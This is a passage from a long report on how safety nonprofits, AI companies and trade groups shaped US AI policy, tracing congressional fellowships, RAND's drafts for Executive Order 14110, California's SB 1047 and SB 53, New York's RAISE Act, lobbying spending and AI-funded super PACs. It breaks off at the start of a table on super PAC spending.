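Congressional offices welcome outside help because they have few experts of their own. When Travis Moore was a congressional aide, he had to ask a large technology company about a cybersecurity bill because nobody in Congress could answer his questions (Bordelon 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*). He later founded TechCongress, which has placed technologists in Congress since 2016. Offices still lacked experts in October 2026, when no member of the House appeared to employ anyone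 who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting a fellow to be the first (Irwin 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign*).

### Who recruits and who pays

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and nonprofits, which often keep paying them. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) cites the same Act as the legal basis for fellows in Congress paid by outside organizations.

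The Horizon Institute for Public Service has the closest ties to the safety camp. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), started Horizon's fellowship in 2022 with almost $3 million. Remco Zwetsloot ran the first round as a consultant to the foundation, then turned the project into a separate nonprofit.

Horizon selects fellows through interviews and a paid work test, and trains them part-time in how the federal government works. Fellows then approach the offices that interest them, and interested offices make offers. Horizon pays the salary while the office directs the work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Most fellows in the 2027 class will earn $130,000 a year, and senior ones at least $190,000. More than 90% of former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy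 or government, so a fellow's influence can last much longer than the fellowship.

Open Philanthropy published a list of the first fifteen fellows, of whom ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to the Senate. At least three had worked at research centres that study existential or long-term risks, which fits the programme's reputation. But one joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a rights group, to work on equity in government technology.

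Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's charities, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. The largest 2024 grants listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* came from National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). Both manage donor-advised funds, which can pass on money without naming the original donor. Horizon takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs.

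### What Politico found

In October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* also reported that a fellow straight from OpenAI worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI developers. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

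Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to draft laws on subjects in which their funders have a stake. Moskovitz, for example, had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that people from this network would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect the largest companies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows.

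Zwetsloot replied that the programme did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. He also denied that money motivated its donors or grantees.

Politico found an August 2022 document that weakens the claim about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. This suggests that the founders hoped to attract people who shared their concerns but did not require it.

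The offices gave varied accounts of what their fellows did. Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip factories and research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Nobody identified any bill text that a Horizon fellow had written.

Blumenthal's licensing plan could easily have come from elsewhere. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, a research organisation that works mostly for the US government, wrote that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients of his email to keep it off the public internet, and RAND later said it was not final. OpenAI also supported licences. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners", so the foundation's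 network wasn't simply carrying out Anthropic's policy. Congress has not passed a licensing law.

By late 2025 Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. (Effective altruism is a charitable movement, and many of its members worry about AI catastrophe.) One of the Republicans, Senator Jim Banks, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped with the bill. Banks was already a prominent critic of China, and national security hawks also wanted tighter chip controls, so the bill can be explained without the fellow's influence.

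### The companies' fellows

In the summer of 2023, Craig Mundie had dinner with the head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which had placed scientists in government for 50 years. Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. He proposed a special group of AI fellows for Congress, since the next regular class would not start until September 2024. He then asked friends at technology companies for money, and six fellows were at work by October.

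| Programme | Who pays | Where its AI fellows worked in Congress in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy at first, later also other foundations and donor-advised funds | Heinrich, Rounds, Blumenthal, House Science Committee, Senate Commerce Committee |
| AAAS rapid response cohort | Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia for about 35%; foundations, nonprofits and individuals for the rest | Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly, Senate Banking Committee |
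| TechCongress | Foundations such as Knight and Ford, with no corporate money since about 2021 | House Science Committee, Senate Commerce Committee, John Thune |

AAAS told Bordelon that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they went. Stretton still objected, as he had to Horizon, and compared the arrangement to banks paying staff on the Banking Committee. The companies had a more direct stake than Moskovitz because Congress was considering rules for their own products. But Mundie's main influence was probably on the choice of subject. He got AI specialists into Senate offices when senators were deciding what to do about AI. Open Philanthropy had done the same by funding a fellowship for AI and biosecurity.

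Heinrich and Rounds each had one Horizon fellow and one AAAS fellow, and Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help start its cohort. If either senator's bill had favoured voluntary testing, for example, outsiders could not have told whether one of his fellows had argued for it, or which one.

Companies also reach the permanent staff. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, June 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit, the ITI Institute, had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, runs a six-week AI course for congressional policy staff, taught through what it calls a "market-oriented lens" (*Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*).

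### RAND and the 2023 order

The Washington Examiner reported that in October 2023 RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told colleagues that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Matheny had been a senior White House technology adviser, and at one point he sat on Horizon's advisory board.

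That December, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which covers the safety and security of AI. Senator Ted Cruz relied on this article in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, and another statement, to Fox News, said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These accounts are compatible, since staff can write drafts without their chief executive being involved.

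Drafts given to the officials writing the order are better evidence of influence than a consultation reply or a listed meeting, but the White House has not published the drafts, so they do not show which sentences officials kept. Cruz also argued that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel on 19 September. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing and may have been recommending ideas that RAND had already given the White House, or that officials had already chosen.

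Cruz also overstated the funding link. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but the organization distributes the Moskovitz family's money. In his letter, he treated the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans, but RAND's work on weapons risks does little to support that motive.

The White House also had advisers from similar circles. Matheny had hired Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown research centre that Matheny founded with Open Philanthropy's money. The Washington Examiner obtained documents showing that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and that the federal government reimbursed it every month (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Buchanan said that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered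 only to the president and senior White House staff.

Biden's order also gave agencies a lot of work, and they reported completing more than 100 actions by April 2024. Cruz noted that they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs and asked four agencies whether outside organisations were supplying the rest of the staff, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding*. His question was reasonable, since TechCongress, for instance, ran a fellowship to help agencies carry out the order.

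### Whose ideas the order contained

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

Safety nonprofits had asked for something similar. In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for governments to regulate access to large amounts of computing power. In July, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed that developers of frontier models register with the government and report to it. Because company researchers helped write the proposal, the idea can't be credited to the nonprofits alone.

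Companies had also agreed to much of what Biden later required. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test new models before release, including for biological and cyber dangers, and share information about risks with governments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September. These voluntary promises did not use a threshold of computing power to define which models they covered. Biden made reporting compulsory using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents demand information from industry.

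RAND and the nonprofits are therefore more likely to have contributed the threshold and the legal duty than the idea of safety testing. The duty had little effect on companies at first, because no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. It also applied only to developers with enormous computing budgets. That counts against Cruz's claim that the order protected established companies, although small firms may reach the threshold later as computing gets cheaper.

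Many people and groups had also pressed for action on biological risk. The order required guidance on evaluating the biological and cyber harms AI could enable, and required the Energy Department to build tools for detecting weapons-related threats, according to a group of senators in a letter published by Senator Reed's office (2024). Alstott had testified to a Senate panel about biological threats in September 2023, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned another panel about them in July. The order also made federal research money conditional on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen purchases. Biosecurity groups had long wanted such screening, but the health department had recommended it to suppliers since 2010, well before lobbying over chatbots began.

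Rights groups also gained from Biden's order, which called for work on discrimination in housing, hiring and public benefits, on privacy, and on AI's effects on workers. Critics who thought the safety network had pushed all other concerns aside were wrong about the order's text.

### What outlived the order

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but some of its work continued under other names or laws.

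| Part of the 2023 order | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on models above 10^26 operations | Ended as a federal duty. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not finished it. California and New York later used the same threshold in their own laws. |
| Government testing of powerful models | Continued. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to carry out the order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. |
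| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Trump ordered officials to revise the rules in May 2025, and his AI Action Plan backed screening that July. |
| Chief AI officers in federal agencies | Kept, under a White House memorandum of April 2025. |
| Protection against discrimination by AI | Mostly dropped, though the April memorandum kept checks on agencies' own high-impact uses of AI. |

The parts of Biden's order about weapons and testing lasted better than the parts about discrimination. Safety nonprofits had reason to be pleased, but security officials and companies that wanted a federal testing body also supported the parts that survived. RAND's drafting doesn't account for why an administration hostile to the order kept them. The vocabulary of the fellowships changed too. TechCongress now calls its fellowship for federal agencies an AI Security Fellowship instead of an AI Safety Fellowship,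 with nearly the same text and the same reference to Biden's order (TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship*).

The closest federal successor to the reporting duty is the order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It asks developers to give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Compliance is voluntary, so the order is closer to the companies' promises of July 2023 than to Biden's order, which required reports but no advance access.

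The administration briefly considered licences for the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, but chose a voluntary scheme. The White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Several companies had planned to send executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May (Fortune, 2026), so they presumably found the terms acceptable. Trump signed the order nearly two weeks later without a ceremony.

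It is unclear whether CAISI has enough staff to review the models. Developers had recently released six in three months, according to an article in Lawfare. Agencies with too few experts tend to borrow them, and Horizon was already offering some. Its new AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which took applications until 22 July 2026, places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

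## Sponsoring a state bill in California and New York

In California, an outside group can officially sponsor a bill. The sponsor often proposes the text, supplies the arguments and rallies support, but a legislator has to introduce the bill. Official analyses name the sponsors. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), for example, lists three advocacy groups under the heading "SOURCE". In Congress and in New York, "sponsor" means the legislator who introduces a bill, so an outside group can draft a bill there without any official document mentioning the group.

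Sponsorship is good evidence that a group wanted a bill and worked on it, but weaker evidence that the group wanted or worked on any particular clause, because the legislator, the committees and opponents can all change the text.

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a safety nonprofit; Encode Justice (now Encode), which organises young people against AI harms; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The last of these probably cared most about CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill would have created for researchers and start-ups.

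The bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. No publicly known model was that large. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, sets out what developers would have had to do:

- Before training, write a safety protocol and have the means to shut the model down.
- Before using or releasing the model, assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks.
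- Hold back any model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
- From 2028, get a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.
- Report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Operators of large data centres would have had to check whether customers meant to train such a model. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have supervised developers, and the attorney general could have sued them.

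The June analysis describes one change that the sponsors helped shape. The bill exempted harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. Committee staff noticed that this might exempt a robot that stabbed people, since its maker could have done the same with a knife. Wiener and the sponsors explained that they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, and the committee rewrote the clause accordingly.

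Industry also changed the bill, though not always as it wished. The original text exempted developers from most of the duties if they certified, before training, that a model would have no dangerous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, pointed out that developers cannot test a model before they train it. The committee agreed and deleted the exemption, which left every developer of a covered model with the full set of duties. The amendment made the bill stricter, yet a researcher counting objections that led to amendments would count it as a success for the Chamber.

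At the same hearing, the committee made outside audits compulsory but did not name anyone who had asked for them. It is clearer where the stronger whistleblower protections came from. In early June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter complaining that existing law mainly protected people who reported illegal acts, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then helped to add the protections, according to a CalMatters article in Local News Matters. The employees' letter and Bauer-Kahan's help are enough to explain this change without any involvement by the sponsors.

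### Anthropic's letter and the veto

In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener made several changes, including abolishing the Frontier Model Division. Around the same time, Wiener told start-up founders that he was open to that. In August he dropped the division and removed the threat of perjury charges, which had led more than 130 founders to sign a letter claiming that developers could go to jail. The duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm became a duty to take "reasonable care". Wiener said he had accepted some of Anthropic's proposals but not all.

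The evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill is stronger than for most lobbying, because there is a dated request, a matching change and an acknowledgement from Wiener, who made the change. Wiener did, however, have a reason to advertise that he had listened to a leading AI company. Losing the division also mattered less than it sounds, because the final bill kept a Board of Frontier Models that would have set auditing standards and updated which models the law covered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he was not certain.

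Most of the other companies remained opposed. Meta, Google and Microsoft wrote long letters against the bill, and CSET reports that OpenAI had major reservations. AI researchers were split, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in favour and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford against.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said it covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. His objection resembles the Chamber's complaint in June that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. But Newsom had already warned at an AI event in May against chasing "a shiny object", so he may have needed little persuading.

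Newsom's objection that the vetoed bill covered only the largest models seems incomplete, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same limit and reserves its main duties for companies with very high revenue. SB 53 leaves out the vetoed bill's ban on releasing dangerous models and the state's power to sue developers over harm their models cause. Sunny Gandhi of Encode thought the power to sue was what worried the companies, telling CalMatters that "liability is alien to tech". The veto seems to fit the companies' complaints better than the governor's message. This is only an inference from comparing two bills that differed in many ways, and by 2025 Newsom could also cite advice from his own experts.

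### The governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047, but the group's final report, published in June 2025, supported publishing safety practices, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders evaluate models. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice, helped write it. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the recommendations mostly mirrored what Newsom had vetoed, except that the report did not seriously discuss legal liability.

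Both sides then used the report to argue their case. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, wrote a letter matching the new bill's clauses to the report's recommendations. The Chamber of Commerce quoted the report's warnings against singling out developers by size and against publishing details of specific vulnerabilities. The Legislature went against the report in industry's favor by dropping compulsory outside audits, and in the sponsors' favor by keeping a threshold based on the developer's revenue. The report probably did more to make a second bill safe for Newsom to sign than to settle its wording.

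### SB 53

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May. On 9 July Wiener announced amendments that added safety duties for developers. Encode AI (2025) published a press release the same day with endorsements from Hinton, Bengio and the chief executive of an AI start-up. The sponsors were now Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor and is not listed among the bill's registered supporters.

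Two analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53* (2025), record changes to the bill. The first, for a hearing on 16 July, contains the committee's own amendments, which Wiener had accepted. The second, for a hearing on 11 September, lists the cuts that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". The table compares both texts with SB 1047.

| Provision | SB 1047 at the veto | SB 53 after the July hearing | SB 53 as signed | Who asked for the last change |
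|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None | Unnamed opponents |
| Liability for harm | State could sue developers over deaths, injuries or damage | No new liability | No new liability | No change in 2025; Wiener had left liability out |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million | Unnamed opponents |
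| Risks from a company's internal use of its models | Assess before use | Publish the assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office | The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had objected to detailed public disclosure |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Employees who work on serious safety risks | The Chamber and its allies had objected to treating contractors as employees |

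#### Cuts without an author

The removal of the audits was the sponsors' most important loss, and the letters do not explain it. The committee added the audits at the July hearing, so the Chamber's letter in the July analysis, written about the previous text, does not discuss them, and they had been removed by the time of its September letter. Transformer reported that companies were making their case mostly in Wiener's office instead of in public, which would explain why the letters leave this out. Other possible explanations for the removal include doubts about whether enough qualified auditors existed, which commenters had also raised with the governor's experts.

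The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but companies that break the law by accident may be worse off. The $10 million figure applied only to a company that repeatedly and knowingly broke the law in a way that put lives at risk. For an accidental breach that endangered nobody, the July text capped the fine at $10,000 and gave first offenders 30 days to put things right. The signed law has a single maximum of $1 million for every violation, with the amount depending on severity, and no such grace period. The Chamber complained in September that a company could now face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. A fine of that size would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that has to pay it.

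Another cut, which received less attention, narrowed the duty to report stolen model weights. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft, but under the signed law they have to report a theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A developer would not have to report a thief who copied a dangerous model and kept it for later use. The analysis doesn't name anyone who asked for this change.

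#### Cuts with a request on file

The Chamber and other technology trade groups requested several of the other changes in their July letter. They objected to letting the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered, and the signed law instead has the state's technology department make recommendations to legislators. They wanted existing model cards to count as transparency reports, which the signed law allows. They also objected that a catastrophe could arise from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and the signed law kept only the single incident. The federal draft of June 2026 does not include that limit.

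The letter also asked for several exclusions from the definition of catastrophic risk. Of these, the September text excluded publicly available data, federal operations and harm to which a model had not materially contributed, but not blackmail, theft by deception or cyberattacks. The Chamber also failed to get 60 days to correct violations, a law aimed at risky models instead of large companies, or a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models that others have modified.

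The Chamber objected to whistleblower protections that defined "employee" to include contractors, arguing that this could cause confusion in employment law. It suggested a new category of "covered person" that would include both groups. The Legislature went further than the Chamber had asked in writing and removed contractors from the protections altogether. As a result, an outside tester who finds a dangerous fault has less protection than an employee would. The Chamber may have asked for more in private, or legislators may have found deletion easier than redrafting.

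These written requests are much stronger evidence of the trade associations' influence than a count of their meetings would be. Their timing fits, their wording is specific, and the committee confirms that legislators were responding to opponents. The evidence has gaps, partly because the official analyses can be out of date. The Senate's floor analysis of the final text, for example, still reprints a letter in which the Secure AI Project praises the attorney general's power to update the law, a power that legislators had already removed.

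#### OpenAI and Anthropic

In a letter on 11 August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The September text of SB 53 included part of what he asked for. It lets the state's emergency office accept federal laws or guidance in place of the bill's incident reporting rules, but only if they are at least as strict, and it does not let the office accept the EU code. Lehane's letter may have led to this provision, but the trade associations had also suggested in July that the bill should anticipate national or international standards.

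Anthropic's influence is clearer. On 7 July it published a proposal for a transparency law that would have covered companies with more than about $100 million in yearly revenue. Nine days later the committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 and cited Anthropic's proposal in its explanation. Legislators raised the threshold to $500 million in September, and the analysis does not name anyone who wanted the higher figure.

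Anthropic was not listed among SB 53's supporters in July, but it was in September, after the cuts. In its letter, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also said the bill would make companies keep doing what Anthropic and others already did voluntarily, and that without a law, competition might push them to do less. Anthropic could sincerely want this and also benefit, since a rival that had spent less on safety reporting would have to catch up.

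Besides safety nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute, the sponsors' coalition included the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and the University of California, where the bill would place CalCompute if possible. CalCompute helped attract supporters who were less interested in catastrophic risk, and Economic Security California Action's director, Teri Olle, praised it as a "public option for cloud computing". Work on CalCompute can't start until the Legislature funds it.

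### What Meta and Google spent in Sacramento

In 2025 Meta spent nearly $5 million on lobbying in California and Google spent more than $3 million, according to Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026). Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports that Google spent more than $3.5 million, lobbying on technology budgets and generative AI. Both companies' spending jumped in the second half of the year, when the Assembly was amending SB 53.

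The figures do not show how much of this was spent on SB 53, and more than 50 AI bills were before the Legislature that session. Both companies reported lobbying on AB 1064, a bill about children's use of chatbots that Newsom vetoed. Its author, Bauer-Kahan, attributes the late surge to the fight over that bill. Meta's 2025 total was also less than it spent in Washington in three months of 2026.

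Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, its highest ever for a quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). Legislators finished SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it during those months, but most of Google's money went to fighting other bills. LAist found that Google gave $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association and $7 million to a trade body, the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The two groups used the money to advertise against two other bills, one of which would have made technology platforms pay news publishers. That leaves about $950,000 for all of Google's other lobbying in the quarter, including any on SB 1047.

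None of these articles gives the sponsors' spending, so they cannot show how much more the companies spent. The companies also have advantages that a spending total doesn't capture. Transformer, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties in the year to August 2025, in a state where Democrats control the Legislature and the governor's office.

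### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the bill, and an industry-funded political committee later campaigned against Bores. Like SB 53, the bill required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have.

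In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, early the next year. Governor Kathy Hochul used this process to reopen the whole text of the RAISE Act. Her opening offer copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced their text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The two sides seemed deadlocked before legislators won back some of what she had cut.

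| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's first offer | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which large developers it covers | Set by computing power | California's definition | Revenue above $500 million |
| Highest fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest fine, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

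eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* describes Hochul's first offer on fines and deadlines, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* sets out the final fines and revenue test. Legislators also gained something that California's law lacks. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and, as Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain, can write further rules. If the office uses that power, the law could become stricter without another vote.

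Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, shortly after President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws. The text did not yet include the agreed changes, as another Morrison Foerster alert, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, noted. Gounardes introduced them as S8828 on 8 January 2026, the Senate passed them 58 to 1, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Until then, the enacted law was the version she had refused to accept, although it had not yet taken effect. The final law applies from January 2027.

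California's privacy committee described New York's RAISE Act as requiring independent audits and used this as an argument for adding audits to SB 53. But the committee's footnote links to an earlier print of the bill, A6453-A, while the governor's announcement, reprinted in Greek News USA's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, gives the later print, A6453-B. The audit requirement may have been removed by the time New York's Legislature voted, in which case California's committee was copying a rule that New York had already dropped.

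Industry pressure is the usual explanation for Hochul's rewrite. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, writes that the changes followed pressure from technology companies, and eWEEK reports that industry groups that had held fundraisers for her pushed hard. Neither article cites a figure from New York's lobbying filings or identifies a clause that a particular company requested. Hochul could also have wanted to match California's rules because developers can more easily follow one set of rules than two.

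Using California's text as the model helped the companies either way. Audits, higher fines and public reports on internal use had been dropped in Sacramento by September, so nobody had to argue against them again in Albany. City & State similarly describes SB 53 as having changed significantly at the request of powerful AI developers. But SB 53's sponsors can also claim some credit for the result, since most of New York's law is now based on a bill they helped write.

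### Three bills, two baselines

Whether the safety camp won or lost depends on the baseline. The table takes the position of the groups that wanted each bill.

| Bill | Compared with no law | Compared with earlier texts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No gain, because of the veto | Lost everything |
| SB 53 | Gain: published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Gain on the text the Senate passed in May 2025; loss on the July text |
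| RAISE Act | Gain: similar duties, with faster reporting and a supervisory office | Loss on the bill the Legislature passed; gain on Hochul's first offer |

Either the May or the July text of SB 53 could reasonably count as "the bill first proposed". The May text had no safety duties for developers, so the law looks like a large advance on it. But the sponsors had announced their fuller aims by July, and they had wanted much more the year before in SB 1047. CSET calls SB 53 "a pared-down version of SB 1047", which is fair if the vetoed bill is the starting point. The July text is probably the fairest baseline for judging the lobbying that followed, because it was published before the opponents' changes and Wiener had accepted all of it.

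SB 1047's score of zero understates what its sponsors achieved. Newsom convened his experts because of the veto, SB 53 grew out of their report, and Hochul took her text from SB 53. Without SB 1047, California and New York probably wouldn't have their current laws, though other pressures might have produced something similar. Several developers had already promised governments that they would test their models, and President Biden's 2023 order had made the 10^26 threshold familiar. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund can therefore claim some credit for SB 53, though it did not sponsor that bill.

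It is harder to tell whether the trade associations succeeded. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53 "unless amended" and never asked in its letters for the state to pass no law at all. If it mainly wanted to avoid audits and liability, it succeeded, but if it privately preferred no law, it lost in 2025 despite the many cuts.

Comparing SB 53 with no law also exaggerates how much the bill changes in practice, at least at first. Anthropic said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were already publishing safety frameworks or similar documents. For such companies, the main effect of SB 53 is that the state can fine them if they ignore their plans or quietly abandon them. This would matter more if competition pushed companies to cut back on safety, and Anthropic supported the bill because of that risk.

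## Campaign money and the fight over federal law

Congress could override the AI laws that California and New York passed in 2025, so companies and safety advocates both spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026. Most of their money went through super PACs, political committees that can accept unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. Super PACs cannot give money to a candidate's campaign or coordinate their advertising with it.

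### How election money can reach a bill

Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), including which candidate each advertisement supported or opposed. These reports are much more specific than the quarterly lobbying forms. A donor can still stay anonymous by giving to a "social welfare" nonprofit, known as a 501(c)(4) after a section of the tax code, which can pass money to a super PAC without naming its own donors.

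Two networks did most of the campaign spending on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its money comes mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has ties to Anthropic. Each network has one super PAC that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

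The two networks' advertisements often had nothing to do with AI, so a candidate's win with this kind of help does not show that voters agreed with the candidate about AI regulation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation by Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience.

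The networks were probably trying to influence legislators as much as voters. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a super PAC's presence or absence can determine who is able to run, and later whether a new member supports a bill the donors oppose. Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that spent about $200 million in 2024 on friendly candidates from both parties. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that a major bill on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to currencies such as the dollar, then became law.

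A legislator who has watched a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may soften a bill without hearing from a lobbyist. The threat can work even if the network never spends the money. Filings do not record this influence, so the best evidence would be testimony from legislators.

### What the networks raised and spent

| Network | Raised, according to filings and trackers | Spent on candidates |
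|---|---|---|
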